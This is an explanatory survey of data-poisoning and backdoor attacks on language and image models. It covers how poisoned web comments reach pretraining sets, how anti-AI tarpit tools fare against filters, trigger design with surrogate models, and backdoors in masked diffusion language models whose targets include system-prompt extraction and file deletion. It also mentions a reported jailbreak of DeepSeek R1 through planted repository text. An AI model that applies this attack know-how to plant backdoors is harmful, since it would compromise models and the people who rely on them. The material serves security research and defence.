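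Language models learn mostly from ordinary web pages, many of which let strangers add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on such a page would end up in a training set, which they call the inclusion probability. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067%.

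Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The first tool, which extracts plain text from a page and discards menus and other clutter, kept about 72% of the poisoned comments. The remaining tools filter whole pages, and 5.5% of the pages passed all of them.

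| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The inclusion probability is the product of the shares:

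$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

If each page an attacker tries has a probability $p$ of putting a poisoned document in the training set, the attacker has to try about $n/p$ pages to get $n$ documents in. Graf and colleagues set $n$ to 250, the number of documents that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. With $p = 0.0013$, the attacker has to try $250/0.0013$, or roughly 190,000 pages. However, 250 short comments on pages about other subjects may not have the same effect as 250 documents made for the attack.

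Most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, and a program can skip them. For a page with one, the chance of inclusion is $0.719 \times 0.055$, or about 4%, so 250 poisoned documents require about 6,300 successful comments. Choosing pages in English should lower that number further, because the language filter rejects more than half of the pages that reach it.

In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to look through about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in an archived page. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, so they did not measure how many real sites would stop an attacker. They also tested only one set of filters, and AI companies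 may use stricter ones.

An attacker can test text against publicly released filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues tried this by having a language model repeatedly rewrite comments based on the filters' output, but the rewritten comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering. The filters evaluate the whole page, so the wording of one comment probably makes little difference.

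Buying adverts appears to be a poor way to get poisoned text into a training set, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Most slots were empty because the advert loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 76% of the slots showed the advert inside a separate frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% contained readable text, but a manual check found only automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

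Some trainers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which is a serious obstacle for many backdoors. Graf and colleagues inserted several kinds of poison into pages that had passed every filter, then had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. In one test, the poison was a harmful question with a trigger string, followed by a harmful answer. The answer's content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Without the trigger, a document can still teach the model harmful content but cannot teach it to associate that content with the trigger.

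If the trainer rewrote every page and the other rates stayed the same, an attacker would need about 94,000 successful comments, instead of 6,300, to get 250 documents with an intact trigger. Random characters, which an attacker might use to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Graf and colleagues used such claims, with no trigger, when they trained models on poisoned text. They did not test whether a trigger made of ordinary words would survive rewriting.

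### Poisoning tools already in use

Some opponents of generative AI already try to feed bad data to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three of their tools. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can redirect crawlers to it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages.

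Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving such content, and looked for them in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. The archives contained 564 different documents from three of the addresses: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. They contained none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers.

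Pages that reach Common Crawl can still be filtered out before they enter a training set. FineWeb, a large public training set drawn from Common Crawl, stops at June 2025, so Zhang and colleagues checked it for Nepenthes pages captured earlier that year. Two crawls had captured 36 such pages, and the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls contained one of them. The page was nonsense about the Red Sox playing the Dutch, but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 is close to the 3.0% that survived when they ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own reproduction of FineWeb's filters.

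Poison Fountain's code passed filters much more often. Three people examined a sample of 164 code documents and found at least one defect, such as broken logic or a misused function, in 66.5%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the tool's code through the filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on public code. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the sampled documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering barely lowered the defect rate. However, StarCoder2's training data come from code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to a repository.

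About 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed the filters of C4 (an older web dataset), 13.0% passed FineWeb's, and 0.1% passed those of DCLM-baseline (another training set). The filters responded mostly to format. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused most of the rejections, and it rejected genuine technical documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's text. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and found that 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

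None of these tools plants a backdoor, because their output has no trigger. The output is at most indiscriminate poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model to test whether it does any harm.

Researchers ran samples from three published backdoor attacks through quality filters like those in public use. One set consisted of film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, and the other two were made for code-completion models and chat models. The acceptance rates for poisoned samples and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the filters accepted more of the poisoned samples. The filters in public use are designed to remove low-quality pages, and a page with a trigger can be of good quality.

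### Has it happened to a deployed model?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov said in 2023 that no backdoor attack of any kind on a production model was publicly known. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two image datasets by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one in CC3M, owned by a speculator who was showing adverts. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could examine only a sample of the domains with changed images.

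Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. Their only source is a post that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming the claim would require showing that the text was in R1's training data and made the bypass possible.

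Pliny also made Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recite obscene song lyrics, using text placed on the web months earlier. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. But Pliny said the model had found the text with its search tool while answering, which requires no influence over training.

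The lack of confirmed cases may mean attackers have easier options. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a large, conspicuous trigger is hardly worth planting, because an attacker can often fool an unmodified model with a change of the same size to the input. But a successful attack could also have gone unnoticed, since ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor.

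## What can an attacker do with data alone, and what stays out of reach?

An attacker who controls only the training data can do nothing more to influence training once the poisoned samples are in the dataset. The trainer then decides how to prepare the data, which network to train and when to stop. Those decisions affect whether the samples create a backdoor, so the attacker's chance of success depends on how much of the dataset they control and how much they know about the trainer's plans.

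### Hostile collectors and outside contributors

In the strong form of the attack, the data collector is hostile and can read the whole dataset, alter any sample or label, and choose exactly how many samples to poison. In the weak form, the collector is honest and an outsider gets a few samples into the dataset. The outsider usually can't see the rest of the data, and may not know how many of their samples the collector kept or which labels those samples received.

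Published attacks assume different kinds of control over the data. In one *BadNets* experiment on handwritten digits, 10% of the training images carried a trigger and a wrong label. Guo and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.17%. A hostile collector could do this, but an outsider would struggle to supply a tenth of a large dataset. Chen and colleagues added only about 50 mislabelled photographs to about 600,000, which an outsider could do if they could choose the labels. People who buy expired domains to poison an image dataset can change the images but not the captions, which are already in the index. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* assumes the reverse, an attacker who changes labels but not images, such as a dishonest annotator.

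An attacker who can read the whole dataset can better choose which samples to poison. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) compared attacks that each poisoned 50 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 54.42% of the time when the images were of high importance to the model and 37.74% when they were of low importance. An outsider who picks images blindly would probably get a result between the two, so choosing well raises the success rate by less than the full 17 points.

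A hostile collector also controls the labels, but the trainer can check them. Guo and colleagues note that attacks that use mislabelled data against an honest trainer usually rely on the assumption that nobody is looking for poison. This assumption matters less when the poisoning rate is low. If 75 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the trainer inspects 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing no poisoned images is about $(1-0.0015)^{1000}$, or 22%. A trainer who finds one or two may take them for ordinary labelling mistakes.

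Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, argue that an attacker who controls only the data is more realistic than one who controls training, because few companies outsource training and a provider caught planting backdoors would ruin its reputation. They also point out that an attacker who adds to a shared dataset must be one of several contributors, so the trainer can record who supplied each sample. Their defence trains a separate classifier on each contributor's labels, using everyone else's images without labels, and lets the classifiers vote. The trigger works only on the classifier trained on the attacker's labels. On CIFAR-10 images with a trigger, the vote was correct 93.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a single classifier trained on all the data.

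This protection depends on the collector being honest. A hostile collector could spread the poisoned samples across many fake contributors, and an outsider with enough accounts could do the same.

### Who controls each step

The table follows a sample from collection to the finished model's use. Its entries apply to both hostile collectors and outsiders, except where the table distinguishes between them.

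| Part of the process | Who controls it | Consequence for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the samples | A hostile collector controls all of it, an outsider only what they submit | Any trigger is possible, but the trainer can see it |
| Labels | The collector or a separate labeller, and sometimes the outsider | Without control of labels, the attacker needs samples whose existing labels suit the attack |
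| Number of poisoned samples | The collector; for an outsider, filters and moderators also decide | An outsider can only estimate the final poison count |
| Order | The trainer, who usually shuffles the data | The attacker cannot concentrate the poison at one point in training |
| Preprocessing and augmentation | The trainer | The trigger has to survive resizing, cropping or rewriting |
| Architecture | The trainer | A trigger designed for one network may work less well on another |
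| Loss | The trainer | The attacker cannot give poisoned samples extra weight |
| Stopping point | The trainer | The attacker cannot test the backdoor and train for longer if it is weak |
| Later fine-tuning | The trainer or the user | The backdoor may fade, and the attacker can strengthen it only by poisoning the new data too |
| Inputs at deployment | Users, who may include the attacker | Somebody has to present the trigger |

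An attacker who also controls the order of the training data can spread the poison more evenly. Training programs process the data in batches and adjust the parameters after each one. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on CIFAR-10 that put 10 poisoned images into every batch of 128 and succeeded more than 98% of the time. A data-only attacker would have to supply about 8% of the dataset to average 10 images per batch, and the number would still vary from batch to batch. With 75 poisoned images among 50,000, only about 17% of batches would contain any poison.

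### Learning the trigger under the trainer's loss

An attacker who controlled the loss could make poisoned samples count more than clean ones, for example by averaging the loss over each group separately and adding the two averages. At a poisoning rate of 2%, each poisoned sample would then count 49 times as much as a clean one. An attacker who controls only the data can get the same effect only by supplying more poisoned samples, such as duplicates, which makes the poison easier to notice.

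A malicious trainer can also shape how the network represents its inputs. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) cites an attack that adds a loss term to control the distance between the network's internal representations of clean and triggered inputs. When that distance is small, a defender has more trouble using the representations to tell the inputs apart. A data-only attacker can choose a subtle trigger but cannot directly shape those representations.

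The attacker therefore has to design samples that work with whatever loss the trainer uses. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studied models that learn to match images to captions and so have no fixed list of classes. With fewer than about 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, putting the trigger patch in the same place on every image worked better. With more than that, random positions worked far better, and the backdoor also responded to a patch anywhere in a test image. This makes the choice between fixed and random positions difficult for an outsider, who has to make it before knowing how many of the images will reach the training set.

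### Getting the trigger through preprocessing and into the model

Trainers rarely use samples exactly as they arrive. They often flip and crop images at random to get more variety from the same data, which can defeat a trigger that sits in one corner. For text, having a language model rewrite web pages removed most of the trigger strings that Graf and colleagues inserted. An attacker who doesn't know about such steps may submit samples that lose their trigger before the model learns from them.

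An attacker who knows how the trainer preprocesses images can also exploit that step. Image classifiers accept images of a fixed size, so the trainer's software scales each one. Guo and colleagues describe a "camouflage" technique for making images whose content changes dramatically after scaling. An attacker can use it to hide a trigger from anyone who inspects the full-size file.

To use the backdoor after deployment, the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input. Dawson and colleagues criticise attacks whose trigger is a precise pattern of faint noise over the whole image, because the systems where a backdoor would do most harm receive their images from a camera or other sensor, and an attacker cannot add such a pattern to everything the sensor records. Guo and colleagues also say that these triggers work only on digital files. Using a pair of glasses as the trigger avoids this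 problem, as does using a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's files.

Small changes to the input can stop a poisoning attack. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested the targeted attack used in the fish-and-dog example and found that it succeeded only 7% of the time when the chosen picture was flipped. A backdoor trigger is meant to work on many inputs, but the attacker still has to make it robust to the changes it will undergo.

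### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know as well as what they control. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

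Full knowledge of a finished model includes its trained parameters, but these do not exist yet when a poisoning attacker makes the samples. An attacker who knows the data, architecture and settings can still rehearse the training run and try out different triggers. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attackers unrealistic but useful for testing how a system would fare in the worst case.

The simplest backdoors, such as the one in the badge example, require no knowledge of the model. Knowing the model matters more when the attacker wants a nearly invisible trigger or to succeed with fewer poisoned samples.

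In *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is a malicious cloud platform that can change the customer's data and training schedule but doesn't know the architecture of the customer's model. This is an odd assumption, because a platform that runs the training could normally read the architecture from the customer's code. But it separates control over training from knowledge of the model, and a data-only attacker who has the training images could also use Zhao and colleagues' method of replacing the missing knowledge.

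### Surrogate models

That method relies on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains or downloads as a stand-in for the trainer's model. Let $g$ be the surrogate, $D'$ the images that the attacker holds, and $t$ the target class. The attacker looks for a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate classify those images as $t$:

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D'}L\big(g(x+\delta),t\big).$$

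The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the pattern hard to see. A common choice allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255. A program starts with some pattern, then repeatedly calculates a small change that would lower the loss, applies it, and trims any value that exceeds the limit. The attacker adds the finished pattern to some training samples and gives them the target label. After the trainer trains the real model, the attacker adds the same pattern to test inputs.

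Such a pattern pushes the surrogate's predictions towards the target class even before any poisoning. If the trainer's model resembles the surrogate, the poisoned samples only have to strengthen a weakness it would have had anyway. Zhao and colleagues compute a separate pattern for each image and penalise changes in colour that people would notice. They train the surrogate on the same clean images as the victim's model. A hostile data collector could do this, but most outsiders could not.

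A surrogate is less useful when its architecture differs from that of the trainer's model. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested this on the image classifier PreResNet18, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Triggers from a surrogate of the same architecture succeeded 96.5% of the time, and those from the closely related ResNet18 succeeded 96.8% of the time. Triggers from two less similar networks, MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0, succeeded 84.1% and 81.6% of the time.

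The same paper also applied the triggers to a classifier trained on clean data. They succeeded 75.5% of the time when the surrogate had the same architecture, and 40.9% when it was EfficientNet-B0. Much of the backdoor's apparent success therefore comes from ordinary adversarial examples, which work without poisoning. Poisoning added 21 percentage points with the matching surrogate and about 41 with EfficientNet-B0, so it partly made up for the poor match.

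### When the attacker holds only part of the data

Many methods that design a trigger with a surrogate model assume that the attacker can train the surrogate on the whole dataset. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. In its scenario, the trainer combines data from several sources and the attacker controls one of them. The attacker knows the class names but nothing about the model or the training.

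The attacker may have only a random selection of images from every class, images from only some of the classes, or only images from a different domain, meaning a different style or origin. For example, photographs of cars in two datasets may differ in resolution and framing even though they belong to the same class.

Li and colleagues use CLIP instead of a surrogate trained on the victim's data. CLIP is a public model from OpenAI that learned to match images and captions from 400 million examples on the web. The attacker gives it a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", which turns it into a classifier for those classes. The attacker can then use CLIP to compute a trigger, and also to add faint noise that hides an image's original content from the network, so that the trigger becomes the most informative part of the image.

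Picking the images to poison at random does not lower the attacker's success rate much. Li and colleagues poisoned a random 1.5% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A plain pixel patch succeeded as a trigger 87.8% of the time, and a faintly blended picture 82.5%. Two kinds of trigger computed with CLIP reached 98.4% and 98.8%.

Having images from only one class limits an attacker more. Li and colleagues showed this on 1,050 satellite photographs in 21 classes, with 5% of them poisoned. In the one-class case, the attacker took all the poisoned images from a single class other than the target and relabeled them as the target class.

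| Trigger | Success with images from all classes | Success with images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| Blended picture | 79.8% | 32.9% |
| Pattern computed with CLIP | 86.0% | 72.2% |
| Pattern computed with a version of CLIP tuned on satellite images | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| The same pattern, plus noise that hides the original content | 99.0% | 86.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call entanglement. A network uses every feature that helps it predict the label. If all the poisoned images show frogs and carry the label "fish", the network can learn that a frog with a trigger is a fish, rather than that anything with a trigger is a fish. The trigger then works less well on a picture of a ship. The drop is larger for a blended picture than for a patch, perhaps because the blended picture's features look more like those of the natural images around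 it.

The table also shows a limit of surrogates. When the attacker had images from all classes, the pattern computed with ordinary CLIP did worse than a plain patch, which needed no surrogate. CLIP was trained on web images, most of which are unlike satellite photographs. Tuning CLIP on satellite images made the pattern as effective as the patch, so an attacker targeting a specialised dataset may need a specialised surrogate.

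In one test, the trainer used CIFAR-10, but the attacker had only images from a different domain, taken from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The backdoor worked more often than when the attacker had images from only one CIFAR-10 class. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker should vary the poisoned images as much as possible. The attack was weakest when the attacker had only images of the target class and left the labels correct.

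### What control of training adds

To measure how much an attacker loses by not controlling training, an experiment has to compare attacks with and without that control on the same model at the same poisoning rate. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a fairly new kind of language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. During training, the program blanks out random words in real text and the model learns to restore them.

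The data-only attack in this study inserts a trigger word, "scooted" or "smirked", at a random place in the first half of a training text and puts the target output at the start of the second half. The program then trains on the text in the normal way. The attack that also controls training makes the same edits but changes how the program hides words. In poisoned texts, it replaces the hidden words with the trigger instead of a blank, which trains the model to turn the trigger directly into the target output.

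Cao and colleagues tested two pairs of trigger and target output on two text collections. One target was a sentence asking for the system prompt (the model's hidden instructions), and the other was a command that deletes a user's files. The table gives the average success rate over the four combinations, with the lowest and highest in brackets. In the fine-tuning rows, training started from a clean model and updated only about 45% of its parameters.

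| Training | Poisoning rate | Data only | Data and control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.1% | 2% (0–9%) | 94% (79–100%) |
| From scratch | 0.5% | 77% (63–93%) | 100% |
| From scratch | 1% | 81% (72–93%) | 97% (93–100%) |
| From scratch | 2.5% | 93% (86–98%) | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.2% (0–1%) | 69% (34–90%) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5% | 15% (0–37%) | 93% (88–98%) |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 42% (2–84%) | 95% (90–100%) |
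| Fine-tuning | 2.5% | 66% (41–91%) | 95% (91–98%) |

When the model was trained from scratch, controlling the training process helped the attacker most at the lowest poisoning rate. The data-only attack was nearly as effective at a rate of 2.5%, so it needed roughly 25 times as many poisoned samples for a similar result. The gap was larger in fine-tuning, where the data-only attack was still much less effective at 2.5%.

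The data-only attacker also had less freedom in choosing the target output. Cao and colleagues varied the target's length while training from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned. Attacks with a one-token target succeeded at most 1.6% of the time. Attacks with a five-token target succeeded 88% or 98% of the time, depending on the trigger, but with 36 tokens these rates fell to 24% and 53%. An attacker who controlled training succeeded at least 87% of the time at every length.

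Cao and colleagues call data poisoning ineffective against these models, which is too strong for their results at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above. They also designed the data-only attack as a simple baseline, and a more carefully designed one might do better. For one combination, the attack's success fell from 93% to 72% when the poisoning rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, so small differences in the table mean little. The failure at 0.1% also doesn't extend to all language models. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of ordinary left-to-right models, and the largest of these learned the backdoor.

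The closest image results suggest that knowing the model gives a smaller advantage, but they are not a matched comparison. Zhao and colleagues quote success rates on CIFAR-10 for attacks in which each class has its own target. An attack that warps the image slightly and uses no information about the model reached 94%, and two attacks with full access to the model also reached about 94%. However, the three attacks use different triggers, and Zhao and colleagues say that even the warping attack assumes some control over the training schedule. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that success rates also depend on the size of the dataset and of the trigger patch, so figures from separate papers are hard to compare. At most, these three results suggest that knowing the model adds little for an attacker who can already interfere with its training.

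## How does ordinary training on mislabelled samples create a backdoor?

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is a mislabelled attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images from classes other than the target class and labels them all as the target class. The trainer then mixes these poisoned samples with the clean ones and trains as usual.

The attacker can add the trigger by stamping or by blending. Stamping replaces some of the pixels:

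$$T(x)=(1-r)\odot x+r\odot k.$$

Here $k$ is a picture of the trigger, $r$ is a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Blending mixes the trigger into the whole image at a ratio $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$T(x)=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,k.$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 200 and the trigger has the value 50 at that point. Stamping changes the pixel to 50, while blending with $\lambda=0.2$ changes it to $0.8\times200+0.2\times50=170$. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods to add faint glasses to their training photographs, using $\lambda r$ as the mask so that the rest of each photograph stayed unchanged.

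### Why gradient descent learns the trigger

A classifier with only two weights can show what happens. Let $c$ be 1 if an image's content looks like the target class and $-1$ if it looks like the other class. Let $s$ be the strength of the trigger, from 0 when the trigger is absent to 1 when it is present. The classifier computes a score $z=w_c c+w_s s$ and gives the target class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

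The training set has 50 clean images of the target class, 50 clean images of the other class and 5 poisoned images. The poisoned images look like the other class and contain the trigger, but their label is the target class. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to a sum over all the samples:

$$\text{pull on }w_c=\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,c_i,\qquad \text{pull on }w_s=\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,s_i,$$

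where $y_i$ is 1 if the label is the target class and 0 otherwise.

Both weights start at 0, so the classifier gives every image a probability of 0.5. Each clean image pulls $w_c$ up by 0.5 and each poisoned image pulls it down by 0.5, for a net pull of $50-2.5=47.5$. Only the poisoned images affect $w_s$, and together they pull it up by 2.5. The classifier therefore learns the image content first.

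To see what happens later in training, suppose $w_c$ is 3 and $w_s$ is still 0. The classifier now gives clean images the right label with 95% confidence, so each one pulls $w_c$ up only slightly, and together they pull it up by $100\times0.0474=4.74$. The classifier is just as confident about the poisoned images, but its prediction doesn't match their training labels, so they pull $w_c$ down by $5\times0.953=4.76$. These two pulls almost cancel, but the poisoned images also pull $w_s$ up by 4.76, and nothing pulls it down.

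The trigger weight therefore grows. When it reaches 6, a poisoned image has a score of $-3+6=3$, and the classifier assigns it to the target class with 95% confidence. Predictions for clean images haven't changed, because $s=0$ for all of them. The classifier now has a backdoor. It labels new images of the other class correctly unless they contain the trigger, in which case it assigns them to the target class.

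A real network could instead fit each poisoned image using a detail unique to that image. But the pull on that detail's weight would be 0.953, a fifth of the pull on the trigger weight. The trigger is the one feature that all the poisoned images share and that always predicts the label they were given.

This works only if the trigger is rare in clean data. If five clean, correctly labelled images of the other class also contained the trigger, the training set would have ten similar images, five with each label. The best the classifier could do is give each label a probability of 50%.

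### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their triggers were a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner, where every clean image is dark. They added mislabelled copies of randomly chosen training images, each stamped with a trigger, and kept the originals, so the training set contained pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and the label.

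One set of 90 attacks used the single pixel as the trigger, with one attack for every pair of a source digit and a different target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images were not given the target label. Another attack trained the model to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, which it did more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a model trained without poisoned images. A further test varied the number of poisoned images, and the attack still worked when they made up 10% of the training set. The summary by Guo and colleagues combines the 10%, the 99% and the 0.17 points into one result, but these figures come from separate tests.

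In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the size of the training steps or batches to make the training error converge. An attacker who controls only the training data can't do that, so these results slightly overstate what poisoned data alone would achieve.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network. The first layer of an image network applies small filters that respond to simple shapes. In the digit models, some of these filters had become detectors for the trigger. A model for traffic signs had no such filters in its first layer, but three groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues suggest that this detector formed over several layers because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appeared at many sizes and angles.

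The traffic-sign model learned from 8,612 American images to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the model classified 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned images. However, training with the bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, from 88.3% to 76.3%.

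To test the backdoor physically, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added digitally to training images can also work on a real object, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it would.

Chen and colleagues used far fewer poisoned samples. In one attack, the trigger was a single photograph of a face. They made five copies of the photograph, changed each pixel value at random by up to 5 out of 255, and labelled the copies as another person. After training on these and about 600,000 clean photographs, the model gave the wrong name to every new noisy copy. The attack succeeded in all ten repetitions with different faces.

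A trigger that has to work on any face needs more samples. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with 57 poisoned photographs showing medium-sized glasses at full opacity. These were less than 0.01% of the training set but about a tenth of the photographs labelled with the target's name, because the dataset had roughly 470 photographs of each of its 1,283 people. The training program also drew the same number of photographs of each person in every pass through the data, so the size of the whole dataset did little to dilute the poisoned samples.

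When Chen and colleagues tested real glasses, they found that edited photographs were not enough and that the attacker also had to add real photographs of people wearing the glasses. Some test photographs taken from extreme angles still activated the backdoor, even though little more than the side of the glasses was visible. Later researchers tried sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes. In their survey of this work, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that physical triggers are often highly effective but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

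### How triggers became harder to see

Because the trainer can inspect the images, researchers have designed triggers that are fainter, and triggers that differ from one image to the next. Some of these designs assume that the attacker controls more than the training data.

*WaNet* (2021), the image-warping attack described earlier, assumes the attacker has some control over the training schedule as well as the data. An outside contributor can submit warped images with wrong labels, but the published success rates are not a reliable guide to what that alone would achieve.

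An attack from 2020 uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each image. An attacker who controls only the data has to finish that generator before the trainer starts, so they can't adjust it as the trainer's model learns. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* describes another attack, which hides a short string in each image as faint noise. One network embeds the string and another recovers it. Neither network involves the trainer's classifier, so the attacker can prepare every sample in advance.

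The most recent designs aim to reduce the number of poisoned samples as well as the visibility of the trigger. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, use a surrogate model to compute one faint pattern for all images. Instead of only trying to change the surrogate's prediction, they move each image's internal representation $F(x)$ towards $\mu_t$, the average representation of the target class:

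$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{x}\big\|F(T(x))-\mu_t\big\|^2 \quad\text{with every pixel change at most }\epsilon.$$

Feng and colleagues choose images to mislabel that lie near the boundary between two classes. Few clean images lie there to hold the boundary in place, so a few wrong labels can move it a long way. They report success rates of at least 90% with 0.01% or less of the data poisoned, which is at most five images in a dataset of 50,000. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point.

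As in the earlier experiment with PreResNet18, some of that success may come from ordinary adversarial examples rather than from poisoning.

The table lists several triggers used in attacks with mislabelled samples. The last column gives the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to Feng and colleagues.

| Trigger | How the attacker makes it | Is control of the data enough? | Lowest poisoning rate |
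|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | Stamps one patch on every image | Yes | 7% |
| Blended picture | Mixes a faint picture into the whole image | Yes | 7% |
| Warp | Bends the image slightly | Only in part | 10% |
| Noise that hides a string | Computes separate noise for each image | Yes | Not listed |
| Adaptive patch | Uses different triggers in training and in use | Yes | 0.3% |
| Optimised faint pattern | Computes one pattern with a surrogate | Yes, with a suitable surrogate | 0.01% or less |

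These poisoning rates depend heavily on the experiment. Feng and colleagues list a rate of 7% for blending, but Chen and colleagues reached 97% success with 115 blended photographs, about 0.02% of their data. They blended random noise into the training photographs at 20% opacity and into the test photographs at 50%. The table is therefore weak evidence that the older triggers need hundreds of times more poison than the newest one.

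### When can a model learn a backdoor at all?

A model needs enough flexibility to learn both the ordinary task and the attacker's rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures this spare flexibility with a quantity called memorisation capacity.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let $h^*$ be the one that labels every real image correctly. Some groups of inputs never occur in ordinary data, such as faces with a particular trigger. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of this kind that we can label however we like and still find a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that gives those labels and agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum prove that the attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity, counted over groups that the available triggers can produce, is at least 1. If it is 0,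 no attack can meet their definition of success. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The two-weight classifier has spare capacity because clean images always have $s=0$, so the trigger weight can take any value without changing clean predictions. More generally, suppose images have $d$ coordinates but clean images vary in only $n_0$ independent directions. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted coordinates, then has a capacity of at least $d-n_0$ for triggers that shift every image by the same amount.

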